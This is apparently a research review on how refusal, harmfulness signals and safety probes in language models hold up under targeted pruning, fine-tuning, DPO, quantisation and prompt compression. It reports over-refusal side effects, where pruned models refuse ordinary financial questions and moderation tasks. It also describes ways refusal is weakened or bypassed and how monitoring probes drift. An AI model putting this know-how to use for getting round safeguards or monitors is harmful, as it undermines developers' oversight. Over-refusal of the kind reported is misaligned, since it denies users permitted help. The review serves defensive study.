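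Pruning slightly reduced the models' general ability. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B, and average scores on a set of reasoning and language tests fell by four or five points. The largest losses were in following instructions, partly because the pruned models had become too cautious.

### Do different kinds of harm share weights?

Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to prune using one kind of harm, then tested the pruned model on another. They excluded requests that involved both kinds, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Removing weights chosen using malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia.

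This may not contradict Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety has no separate part of the weights. They examined broad directions of change across whole weight matrices, and a few thousand individual weights could matter for harmful answers without forming such a direction. They also looked for what safety training had added, while Orgad and colleagues looked for what produces harmful text.

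The shared weights don't account for every kind of bad behaviour. Removing them before fine-tuning a model on narrow material, such as bad medical advice, only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. Removing weights chosen using the bad advice itself reduced it in every model and domain tested, although the models still learned to give the bad advice.

### Generation, refusal, explanation and detection

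The most important experiment for monitoring compared four abilities: generating a harmful answer, refusing a harmful request, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm by answering yes or no. The table shows how removing the weights for harmful generation affected each ability. For the rows marked "bypassed", the researchers first kept the model from refusing.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Llama-3.1-8B: after | Qwen2.5-14B: before | Qwen2.5-14B: after |
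|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, 0 to 1 (bypassed) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests judged harmful (bypassed) | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful (bypassed) | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations, 1 to 5 (bypassed) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Detection questions refused | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
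| Explanation questions refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Both pruned models almost completely lost the ability to answer harmful requests but still recognised nearly all of them. But Llama also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, which reduced its average accuracy across the two kinds of request from 98.5% to 84%. The harmless requests were counterparts of the harmful ones, so the error rate on everyday requests could be much lower.

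The last two rows show that pruned Qwen refused almost every request to explain or detect harm, even though it could do both once the researchers set refusal aside. Without a further change, the pruned model would be nearly useless for content moderation.

The models also became more cautious about harmless topics close to forbidden ones. On ordinary questions about financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. Qwen2.5-14B rarely refused, but it began 73% of its answers with an apology, which it had never done before. Some of the removed weights evidently helped suppress refusal. However, the drop in harmful output remained when the models could not refuse, so over-refusal doesn't explain it.

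### Removing refusal does more damage to recognition

Orgad and colleagues then did the opposite, removing weights that suppress harmful answers, which have strongly positive scores. Llama's refusal rate fell from 85% to 6% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 100% to 4%. Without any other bypass, the models' harmfulness scores were 0.73 and 0.78. Harmful generation and refusal can therefore each be impaired while the other still works. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation and treat it as evidence that two abilities depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

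This intervention impaired recognition more than the first did. Qwen classified only 63% of harmful requests as harmful, compared with 90% after the removal of harmful generation. Llama classified 39% of harmless requests as harmful, and the quality score for its explanations fell from 4.6 to 3.0.

An older method of removing refusal, which deletes about 2,600 times as many weights, damaged Qwen's ability to recognise harm even more. The model judged only 18% of harmful requests to be harmful and gave absurd explanations. For example, it said a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

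The location of the weights may help explain this. Removing refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers was as effective as removing them from the whole model. In Llama, these were layers 11 to 15, close to where Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike, so damage there could easily affect both. The weights for harmful generation were more widely spread, and removing them from any one quarter of the layers was not enough to reproduce the effect in any model.

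The researchers also tried to remove the ability to recognise harm, but in Llama they could not do so without destroying trivia accuracy and coherent writing. This is reassuring for developers, because an update that accidentally destroyed this ability would probably cause obvious damage to other abilities too.

The pruned Qwen model judged none of the harmful requests to be harmful, yet it still refused 81% of them, and its explanations of harm scored 4.5 out of 5. A model can therefore answer a yes-or-no question about harm incorrectly and still use information about harm in other ways.

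### Safety training makes the split cleaner

Harmful abilities are much more clearly separated from useful ones in models with safety training. Orgad and colleagues measured how far they could reduce harmfulness while losing no more than five percentage points of trivia accuracy. With one bypass, they reduced it by 48% in the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 92% in the chat version.

OLMo-3-7B is an open model with published versions from each stage of training, so the researchers could see when the separation appears. The final column shows whether the separation remains when they also remove refusal, which they did only for versions trained to follow instructions.

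| Latest stage of training | Reduction with one bypass | Reduction with refusal also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37% | Not tested |
| Middle stage of pretraining | 46% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seems to work mainly by strengthening refusal, since most of its effect disappears when the model can't refuse. From DPO (preference training) onwards, pruning also impairs the model's ability to write the harmful answer. The final drop from 83% to 73% depends on the strict five-point limit on lost accuracy. With a ten-point limit, the reductions are 94% and 96%.

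These comparisons don't prove that DPO causes the separation, because each version has also had more training than the one before. Other models provide some evidence that the separation is linked to safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed a reduction of only 12% once refusal was removed. The pretrained version of Qwen2.5-14B already showed a 93.5% reduction with one bypass, but it also refused or gave warnings in 48% of its answers, so its pretraining data probably included examples of refusal.

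How well the two abilities separate also depends on model size. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, the researchers found no useful separation at 1.5 billion parameters. Separation at 7 billion had significant drawbacks, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models separated best. So a developer can't assume that this kind of removal will work on a small model or on one without safety training.

### Fine-tuning brings much of the ability back

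Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers. Thirty examples could hardly teach a model everything it needs to know about malware, fraud and weapons, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning.

But the recovery was incomplete. A second language model rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. After the same fine-tuning, unpruned models had a median rating of 9, and pruned models received more low ratings. Some of the pruned models' answers had the format of a harmful response but no usable detail. When the researchers asked for a poem praising the Holocaust, the unpruned Llama wrote one, while the pruned version condemned the genocide.

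Pruning thus gives limited protection to a model whose weights anyone can download. It is more useful to a company that controls all further training of its model. But even ordinary fine-tuning partly reversed the benefit, leaving the pruned Qwen2.5-32B only 32% less harmful than the unpruned version.

### Suppressing French without losing it

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports a similar split between producing and understanding in an example unrelated to safety. Suppressing a single sparse autoencoder feature for French stopped Gemma 3 from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. The paper concludes that such interventions change what a model tends to write without changing its knowledge.

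A single feature can strongly control which language a model writes in. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), researchers switched the output of two Gemma models from English to another language, with up to 90% success, by changing one feature at one layer.

Models aren't trained to refuse French, so a model can evidently stop producing something while still understanding it, even without safety training. The French case doesn't contradict the OLMo results, because suppressing a feature while the model runs is a different intervention from deleting weights. But it suggests that the split between producing and understanding also occurs outside harmful content. It also gives a reason to distrust claims that an intervention has "removed a capability" when the only evidence is that the model no longer displays it.

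### Preference training bypasses toxicity

DPO itself can have the same effect. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used it to make GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B less toxic and then looked for what had changed inside. They treated each MLP layer as a collection of neurons, each of which adds a vector to the residual stream:

contribution = σ(k·x) × v

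Here x is the incoming activation, k determines which activations trigger the neuron, and v is what the neuron adds when triggered. The function σ keeps the contribution small unless k·x is positive. To find toxic neurons, the researchers trained a linear probe that identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then looked for neurons whose v pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons made swear words and insults more likely.

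DPO reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons were still there. Every part of the weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Small changes in many earlier neurons had shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic neurons less strongly. In Llama 2, the gates that control how much each neuron contributes reduced the toxic neurons' contribution.

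For example, suppose k·x was 2 before training and is 0.2 afterwards. The neuron now adds very little, but v hasn't changed. Multiplying k by 10 brings k·x back to 2 and restores the toxic contribution. Doing this to seven neurons in GPT-2 raised its toxicity to 0.458, slightly above the original level. Similar changes in Llama 2 raised toxicity from 0.138 to at most 0.244, still below the 0.359 measured before DPO.

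Toxic neurons explain only part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models without DPO and set only their toxic neurons to the activity levels they would have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. About half of the neurons moved the activations away from toxicity and the others moved them towards it, but the net effect was a reduction.

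Yang and colleagues agree that the toxic capability survives and describe it as "thinly masked", but their result changes where a developer should look for damage. If the protection is spread across the whole network, a small disturbance anywhere could weaken it, and a developer who checked only a few toxic neurons after an update would miss most of the damage.

DPO barely changes the weights, yet it makes harmful generation easier to separate in OLMo. Both can be true because the pruning score depends on the gradient as well as the weight, and small changes throughout a network can alter which weights matter for an answer. The two findings may also describe different processes, since the models and training data differ greatly.

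### Would a monitor still work on the pruned model?

The pruning results count against a general version of the hypothesis, in which removing something harmful from a model also removes the information that monitors rely on. The pruned models' answers suggest that they kept most of that information. They also refused more than before, so the information doesn't seem to have been disconnected from refusal.

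Orgad and colleagues deliberately left knowledge in place, so their results are weaker evidence about the blind spots that Barez and colleagues warned of, which come from removing knowledge. A model can lose the ability to write malware and still recognise it, even if removing its knowledge about malware would impair that recognition.

The results also don't show that an existing probe would keep working. Orgad and colleagues did not run activation probes on the pruned models, and a model's answers are an unreliable substitute. After losing its detection weights, Qwen judged none of the harmful requests to be harmful but still refused most of them, so a probe might have found a clear signal that its answers didn't reflect. Conversely, a model might answer correctly using information that has moved to a direction the old probe doesn't read.

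Llama's false alarms are a good reason to test this. Pruning may have moved the activations for harmless requests closer to those for harmful ones, in which case a frozen probe with its old threshold could also flag too many harmless requests. Pruning may instead have made the model more inclined to answer "yes" without changing the harmfulness signal. Running the frozen probe on the same requests would distinguish the two, and refitting the probe would show whether any lost accuracy could be recovered.

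The choice of layer for a probe would matter less here than with RMU, because the weights for harmful generation are spread widely through the model. In Llama, the narrowest range that reproduced the full effect of pruning was layers 2 to 17, so a probe in the middle of the model would almost certainly read activations that the pruning had changed.

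## Why can a fine-tuned or compressed model stop refusing?

Developers often fine-tune a chat model to suit their customers, or compress it to save memory, and expect it to keep refusing harmful requests. Either change can make it refuse far fewer of them. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's activations still show that a request is harmful, but this information has weakened by the time the model starts its answer. This suggests that fine-tuning disconnects the information from refusal. The cause is less clear for compression, because the evidence comes mostly from counting refusals.

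### Harmless training data can weaken refusal

According to Cao and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget the difference between harmful and harmless requests, or that its training to be helpful might conflict with its training to be harmless. They didn't test whether forgetting was the cause.

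The kind of data used for fine-tuning strongly affects whether a model keeps refusing. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The model declined to explain how to rob a bank before this training, but began to plan the robbery afterwards. After the same amount of training on maths word problems instead, it still declined.

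In the LoRA runs on seven chat models, training on the Alpaca instructions weakened refusal (raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points) in all 21 cases. Two other collections of instructions did so in 18 and 15 of 21 cases. The maths problems weakened refusal in only one of the seven models, and medical exam questions in none. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by up to 26 points, so a developer who has tested one fine-tuned model can't assume that the next one, trained on the same data, will refuse as often.

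### The signal weakens just before the answer

The harmfulness signal remains at the request's last token but weakens at the last template token, just before the answer, so forgetting doesn't explain these failures. Cao and colleagues placed each request on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. In the models with weakened refusal, the harmful requests that a model answered had a median position of 0.39 at the last template token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests were still at 0.95.

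For example, after the Alpaca training, Llama responded to a request about scraping email addresses by listing tools, when it should have declined. The request's position at the last template token had fallen from 0.65 to 0.01. The position of a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model refused it. The original model's scores gave little indication of which requests the fine-tuned model would answer.

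The signal also weakens before most of the change in behaviour occurs. Cao and colleagues followed 22 runs that ended with weaker refusal. After 200 training examples, the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last template token had halved, nearly reaching its final level, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order suggests that the weaker signal causes the loss of refusal, but one underlying change could produce both.

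Fine-tuning disturbs the model's representations at this token in general. A probe for whether a request is long kept 58% of its separation at this token in the models with weakened refusal and 72% in the others. For harmfulness, the separation kept was 38% and 87%, so the harmfulness signal tracks refusal much more closely than the length signal does.

Drift accounts for part of the change at this token. Suppose the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations is (4, 0) before fine-tuning and (2, 2) afterwards, and the spread of the activations stays the same. A frozen probe, which still uses the old direction, keeps 2/4, or 50%, of its separation. A refitted probe, which uses the best new direction, keeps √8/4, or about 71%. In the models with weakened refusal, the frozen probe kept 38% and the refitted probe kept 67%. Refitting recovers the part that rotated, but about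 a third of the separation is still lost. The model as a whole therefore shows disconnection, with a mixture of drift and partial loss at the last template token.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) add causal evidence in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, which studies models deliberately fine-tuned on harmful examples. They replaced the activations at one layer of such a model with those of the original model. This restored refusal when the layer was at or beyond a certain depth, even though the layers above it kept their fine-tuned weights. Those layers could therefore still produce a refusal when they received the original model's activations.

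They also found that base models, which have had no safety training, separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the chat models built from them (AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 for base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for chat models). Most of this ability therefore comes from pretraining, while safety training teaches the model to refuse. This may be why fine-tuning can remove refusal so easily and leave the harmfulness signal in place.

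### Anchoring the refusal direction

If refusal weakens because activations move, a developer could try to keep them from moving during training. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) first measured the movement by fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten epochs, or passes through the data. At several points, they recomputed the refusal direction and used cosine similarity to compare it with the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch, and it consistently drifted strongly in the layers closest to the output.

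Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss + α × average over training examples of Σ |r·x_now − r·x_start|

Here r is the original refusal direction at a given layer, x_start is a token's activation before fine-tuning, and x_now is its current activation. The sum covers every layer and every token of the training answer. Suppose r is (1, 0) and an activation starts at (3, 2). If training moves it to (1, 2), the sum grows by 2. If training moves it to (3, 5) instead, the sum doesn't change, because movement at right angles to r isn't penalized.

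With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the penalty usually reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without making the model worse at its new task. With α at 1 or 2, the model was safer but learned the task less well. Du and colleagues therefore developed a version that applies a strong penalty early, when the drift is fastest, and then switches to ordinary fine-tuning. It also adds 1,000 safety-related examples. They report better overall results than existing defences on all three models, including when an attacker had put harmful examples in the training data.

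The extra safety examples matter because the penalty, like a retain set in unlearning, limits changes to activations mainly on text similar to the training data. But safety examples can preserve refusal without any penalty, so anchoring may not account for all of the combined method's success.

Du and colleagues measured drift in the refusal direction, and the effect of the penalty suggests that this drift contributes to the loss of refusal. Their measurements can't show whether the signal also shrank, because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, the vectors (4, 0) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, even though the second is a quarter as long. The measurements also don't show whether the model's representation of harmfulness survived, which would require a separate probe at the request's own tokens.

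### How harmfulness directions form during training

Harmfulness directions also move during a developer's own training. Maruyama and Pace tracked them through 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from random initial weights to the finished chat model. For each version, they computed a direction for harm in general and one for each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, using differences between average activations at layer 15.

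These directions shifted most between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, and that shift lasted through the later stages. The relationships between the directions for different kinds of harm were more stable. They formed within the first few thousand training steps, and the directions never merged into one. The violence direction stayed close to the general harm direction. The privacy direction remained much further away, although supervised fine-tuning brought it somewhat closer.

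The average activation for harmless prompts moved at the same points in training as the averages for harmful ones. Most of the movement therefore seems to have occurred because the whole activation space reorganised, so a rotated harmfulness direction doesn't by itself mean that a model has lost the concept. This evidence of drift comes from only one model.

Maruyama and Pace also used directions from six versions to steer the finished chat model. Directions from the start of training produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect. Directions from pretraining step 100,000 onwards had modest effects, and those taken after supervised fine-tuning increased refusals sharply even with a small push. Pushing the other way reduced refusals only slightly from a baseline of about 31% on a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. Harmfulness at this layer seems to be only one of several contributors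 to refusal, so weakening it may not stop a model from refusing.

In an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace tested whether directions from one version of the model could classify prompts in another. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards still worked in the finished chat model, while those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 became much less accurate there. However, the test used the same kind of prompts as the training data. On such prompts, even a model with random weights had a high AUROC, probably because the harmful ones could be identified by particular words. The later directions may therefore have worked partly by detecting those words.

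### Quantised weights can lose refusals without losing quality

Compression can damage refusal more than other abilities, even though it doesn't train the model on new answers and so can't teach it to comply. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about seven billion parameters. In nine quantised versions, text quality improved or fell by less than two points, but refusals fell by 12 to 68 points.

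Seven of those nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two common methods that store weights in four bits. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.5 points higher than the original on BERTScore, an automatic measure of text quality, but its refusal rate on harmful requests was 68 points lower. A developer who checked only text quality would probably have approved it. A widely used five-bit format was much safer, changing refusal rates by at most 2.7 points when a language model judged the refusals.

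Rotation of the refusal direction doesn't explain these losses. Kadadekar examined 17 versions, including unquantised ones, and the direction's cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every quantised one. The neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 39% more rounding error than other neurons, but this was also true in versions that kept refusing.

The refusal direction can stay the same while the activations for requests move along it. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's component along this direction is at least 1, and the average is 1.2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. If quantisation lowers the harmful average to 0.9, the line between the two averages still points the same way, but the average harmful request no longer triggers a refusal. The direction could also stay the same if the link between harmfulness and refusal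 broke. The evidence therefore counts against a large rotation, but it can't show whether the signal weakened or the link broke.

### Why outliers matter

Rounding damages refusal most when it affects the few numbers that refusal depends on. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) studies this in the KV cache, where a model stores the key and value vectors that its attention layers have computed for earlier tokens. The cache grows with the conversation, so developers often quantise it without quantising the weights.

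At four bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests that it had refused before, though its perplexity rose by only 3%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at three bits and 91.8% at two. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% at four bits, but its perplexity was already extremely high at six, so a developer would have noticed the damage. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals even at eight bits, with one of the formats in vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

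Each number in a key or value vector is a channel, and a few channels, called outliers, have a much wider range than the rest. The simplest quantisation method uses one rounding step size for the whole layer. With b bits, it divides the widest channel's range R into 2^b − 1 equal steps.

Suppose the outlier has a range of 60 and a channel that refusal depends on has a range of 12. Four bits give 15 steps, so if the two share a scale, each step is 60/15 = 4. If the refusal channel is 1.5 for a harmful request and −1.5 for a harmless one, both values round to 0 and the difference disappears. If the refusal channel has its own scale, each step is 12/15 = 0.8, and the values round to 1.6 and −1.6.

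Separate scales don't help if refusal depends on the outlier channel itself, because its step is 4 either way. The overlap between refusal channels and outliers therefore determines which repair can work. Xu and colleagues express this as the share of the squared rounding error that separate scales remove:

share removed = 1 − (average of R_c² over the refusal channels) / R²

Here R_c is the range of channel c. The formula holds because a step of size s produces an average squared error of about s²/12, and s is proportional to the range. In the example, the share is 1 − 12²/60² = 0.96. With complete overlap, R_c equals R and the share is 0. The approximation assumes fairly fine steps, so it becomes less accurate at very low precision.

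Perplexity can miss damage to refusal because it depends on the whole activation, while refusal depends on a small part of it. If the refusal directions carry only a hundredth of the average energy (squared size) per dimension, the same noise leaves them with a signal-to-noise ratio 100 times lower than average. Xu and colleagues say a fraction between a thousandth and a hundredth would explain the mismatch they observed between perplexity and refusal.

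To choose a repair, they quantise one layer at a time to find where the model loses most refusals. At that layer, they compare the losses with a shared scale and with separate ones:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale)

Per-channel reduction (PCR) is the fraction of lost refusals that separate scales prevent. If a model loses 30% of its refusals with a shared scale and 6% with separate scales, PCR is 0.8. A value above 0.7 suggests giving each group of 64 channels its own scale, while a value below 0.3 suggests leaving the critical layers unquantised. When many layers contribute to the damage, a developer may need to do both. The test correctly predicted which repair would help in nine models and in a tenth from another family. The best repairs recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals and slowed the model by less than 1%.

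*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) uses these differences to reconcile claims that refusal depends on one direction with claims that it depends on several. The paper argues that models range from concentrated to distributed refusal, and that where a model falls on this range depends on its training after pretraining, not its architecture. This could explain why models of similar size fail at such different precisions.

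If two values in a channel round to the same number, no probe can recover the difference from that channel, so the proposed mechanism is erasure within a channel. Other channels and layers may still preserve the harmfulness signal. At two bits, Yi-9B answered more than half of the unsafe requests it had previously refused and wrongly refused 85.2% of safe ones, up from 2.0%. It seems to have lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but its behaviour alone can't prove erasure. For Mistral at four bits, the refusal results aren't enough to tell which of the three outcomes occurred.

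### Pruning can replace refusals with nonsense

Ordinary pruning removes weights without regard to safety, unlike pruning aimed at harmful output. A common method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared Wanda with four-bit quantisation in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They tested the model on harmful inputs and used another language model to sort the answers into three groups.

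| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Wanda, 10% of weights removed | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| Wanda, 20% removed | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| Wanda, 30% removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| Four-bit quantisation | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Between 30% and 50% pruning, refusals fell sharply, but so did compliance. Incoherent output rose by 18 points, which suggests general damage rather than a specific loss of refusal. Four-bit quantisation preserved refusals better than 30% or 50% pruning. But it also kept the model coherent, so the quantised version complied with more harmful requests than the most heavily pruned one.

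Elluru and colleagues also identified the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal and pruned half the weights in only those components. The model still refused 32.5% of harmful inputs, almost the same as the average of 32.6% after pruning random sets of 30 components. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on many components and can persist after damage to any small group of them.

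In the image-processing parts of two other models, pruning rotated and weakened many of the features it preserved. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, shared features had an average cosine similarity to their original versions of 0.47 after pruning and 0.73 after quantisation. The researchers measured this drift on questions about the colour and size of objects. It doesn't show what happened to harmfulness or refusal, so the reason for the lost refusals remains unclear.

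### Compressing the prompt

A model can also stop refusing when its weights and cache are intact but its input has changed form. Context compression uses a separate encoder to turn a long text into a shorter series of vectors, which the model receives in place of the text's tokens. Developers train these encoders mainly to preserve the information needed to reconstruct the text. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) compressed whole harmful requests with two encoders, ICAE and ARC. The table shows how often the models refused requests from two standard collections.

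| Model and encoder | AdvBench: plain text | AdvBench: compressed | AdvBench: steered | HarmBench: plain text | HarmBench: compressed | HarmBench: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 99.6% | 91.0% | 100% | 99.0% | 77.0% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.7% | 20.4% | 81.2% | 57.5% | 16.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 93.5% | 70.2% | Not tested | 84.0% | 47.5% | Not tested |
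| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 42.9% | 31.5% | Not tested | 28.5% | 23.5% | Not tested |

To find out why refusals fell, Nguyen and Lin trained probes on uncompressed prompts to predict whether the two ICAE models would refuse. Harmful requests that the models refused as plain text had large positive projections onto the probes' refusal direction. After compression, the average projection of these requests became negative, close to that of requests the models would answer. The models still wrote relevant answers to harmful requests, so the compressed vectors must have kept much of the requests' meaning.

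The repair, Memory Steering, changes the compressed vectors before the model receives them. Nguyen and Lin first compressed each training prompt twice, once as written and once with an added note that it violated the safety guidelines. The average difference between the two versions gave a steering vector Δ_k for each position k. A small classifier then estimated the probability p_k that the compressed vector m_k contained unsafe intent:

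new m_k = m_k + α × p_k × Δ_k

With α = 2, a vector with p_k = 0.9 moves by 1.8Δ_k, while one with p_k = 0.05 moves by only 0.1Δ_k. The table gives results at this strength. With the classifier, the models still refused almost no harmless requests, but steering without it made them refuse many, especially Llama 2.

This is the clearest case of disconnection under compression. The classifier could detect unsafe intent in the compressed vectors, and the models could still refuse when steered, but without steering the vectors often failed to trigger refusal. Some drift may also contribute, because the researchers trained the refusal probes on plain text, and compressed input may shift all of a model's activations. The test is also harsher than normal use, where a system compresses a long document but leaves the user's request as text.

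## Do probes still work after the model has been updated?

The updates that weaken refusal also change the activations that probes read. After an update, a frozen probe usually still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but its threshold is often wrong. An operator who checks only AUROC can therefore miss that the probe now flags 15 times as many harmless requests, or catches half as many harmful ones. The signal rarely disappears from the activations, so drift causes most of this damage, and an operator can often repair it without new labels.

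### Fine-tuning does more damage than quantisation

Duan ran the broadest test, on two chat models (Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B) and four kinds of monitor. Three of the monitors detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations. The fourth, "refusal-compliance", separates unsafe prompts from the safe look-alikes in XSTest, so despite its name it doesn't detect whether the model refuses. Duan trained linear probes at six layers, five times each on different samples of the data, and applied them unchanged after up to twelve updates. The experiment produced 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and sample.

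| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
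| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging a LoRA addition into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from what the model learned and not from how the operator runs it. The comparison can't show that QLoRA, which trains a LoRA addition on a model already quantised to four bits, is worse in itself. It looks like the riskiest update, but its row covers only safety fine-tuning, while the LoRA rows also include general and privacy fine-tuning.

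The probes for personal information were the most fragile. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. A third of all cells involved only quantisation, which did hardly any damage. Among fine-tuned models alone, the rate for personal information was above 80%. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to handle personal information differently. Duan also suggests that the presence of a phone number or an address is a narrow feature, which training can displace more easily than a broad one like harmfulness.

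A small fall in AUROC can hide a larger loss of detection. The harmfulness probes' median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Probes on the model's answers may also be more fragile than probes on the prompt. In a check of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for the answer probes and 0.030 for the prompt probes.

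The 2,520 cells are far from independent, since they come from two models and a handful of fine-tuning runs. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to be convincing despite this, and it appeared in both models. The exact percentages could easily differ in a third model.

Duan also tried to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update, such as the layer and how well the probe separated the classes. For a type of update not in the predictor's training data, predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model not in that data, the difference was much smaller (0.67 compared with 0.64). An operator could use such predictions to decide which probes to test first, but would still have to test them.

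### Realigning the activations

Duan refitted probes in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so drift caused most of the loss.

Refitting needs labelled examples, but realignment doesn't. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation back into the old one as closely as possible. The frozen probe then scores the result:

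score = w·(A x_new)

In the two-dimensional example of drift, a 90° rotation turned (2, 1) into (−1, 2), and the frozen probe's score fell from 2 to −1. If A rotates the activation back, the score returns to 2. The operator needs the old model's activations for the prompts, but doesn't need to know which prompts are harmful.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The probes in 105 of them didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Recovering half the lost AUROC was enough to count as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but recovery was often nearly complete. Privacy probes started at 0.855 and lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861. When Duan deliberately mismatched the prompts while fitting A, the probes got worse, so the repair depended on real correspondence between the two models.

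Other evidence is less favourable. Shire and Kim summarise an anonymous 2026 submission, *Fighting the Drift*, which applied frozen probes to two models at successive stages of training. Realigning the probes closed much of the performance gap between them and refitted probes. But sometimes performance levelled off below that of a refitted probe, and sometimes realignment did worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

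### Good ranking, wrong threshold

Shire and Kim tested whether a probe's threshold holds up after a model update as well as its ranking of prompts does. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, kept it fixed, and measured what the probe flagged after 16 publicly released updates. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, giving 18 combinations of update and dataset.

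The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells and fell by more than half in another. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these cells, so every probe would have met Duan's criteria. The largest rise in false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the base version of Mistral-7B became a chat model. That probe's AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful prompts follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags every harmless prompt that scored above 1.33 before the update, which is about 9% of them.

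| Change to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
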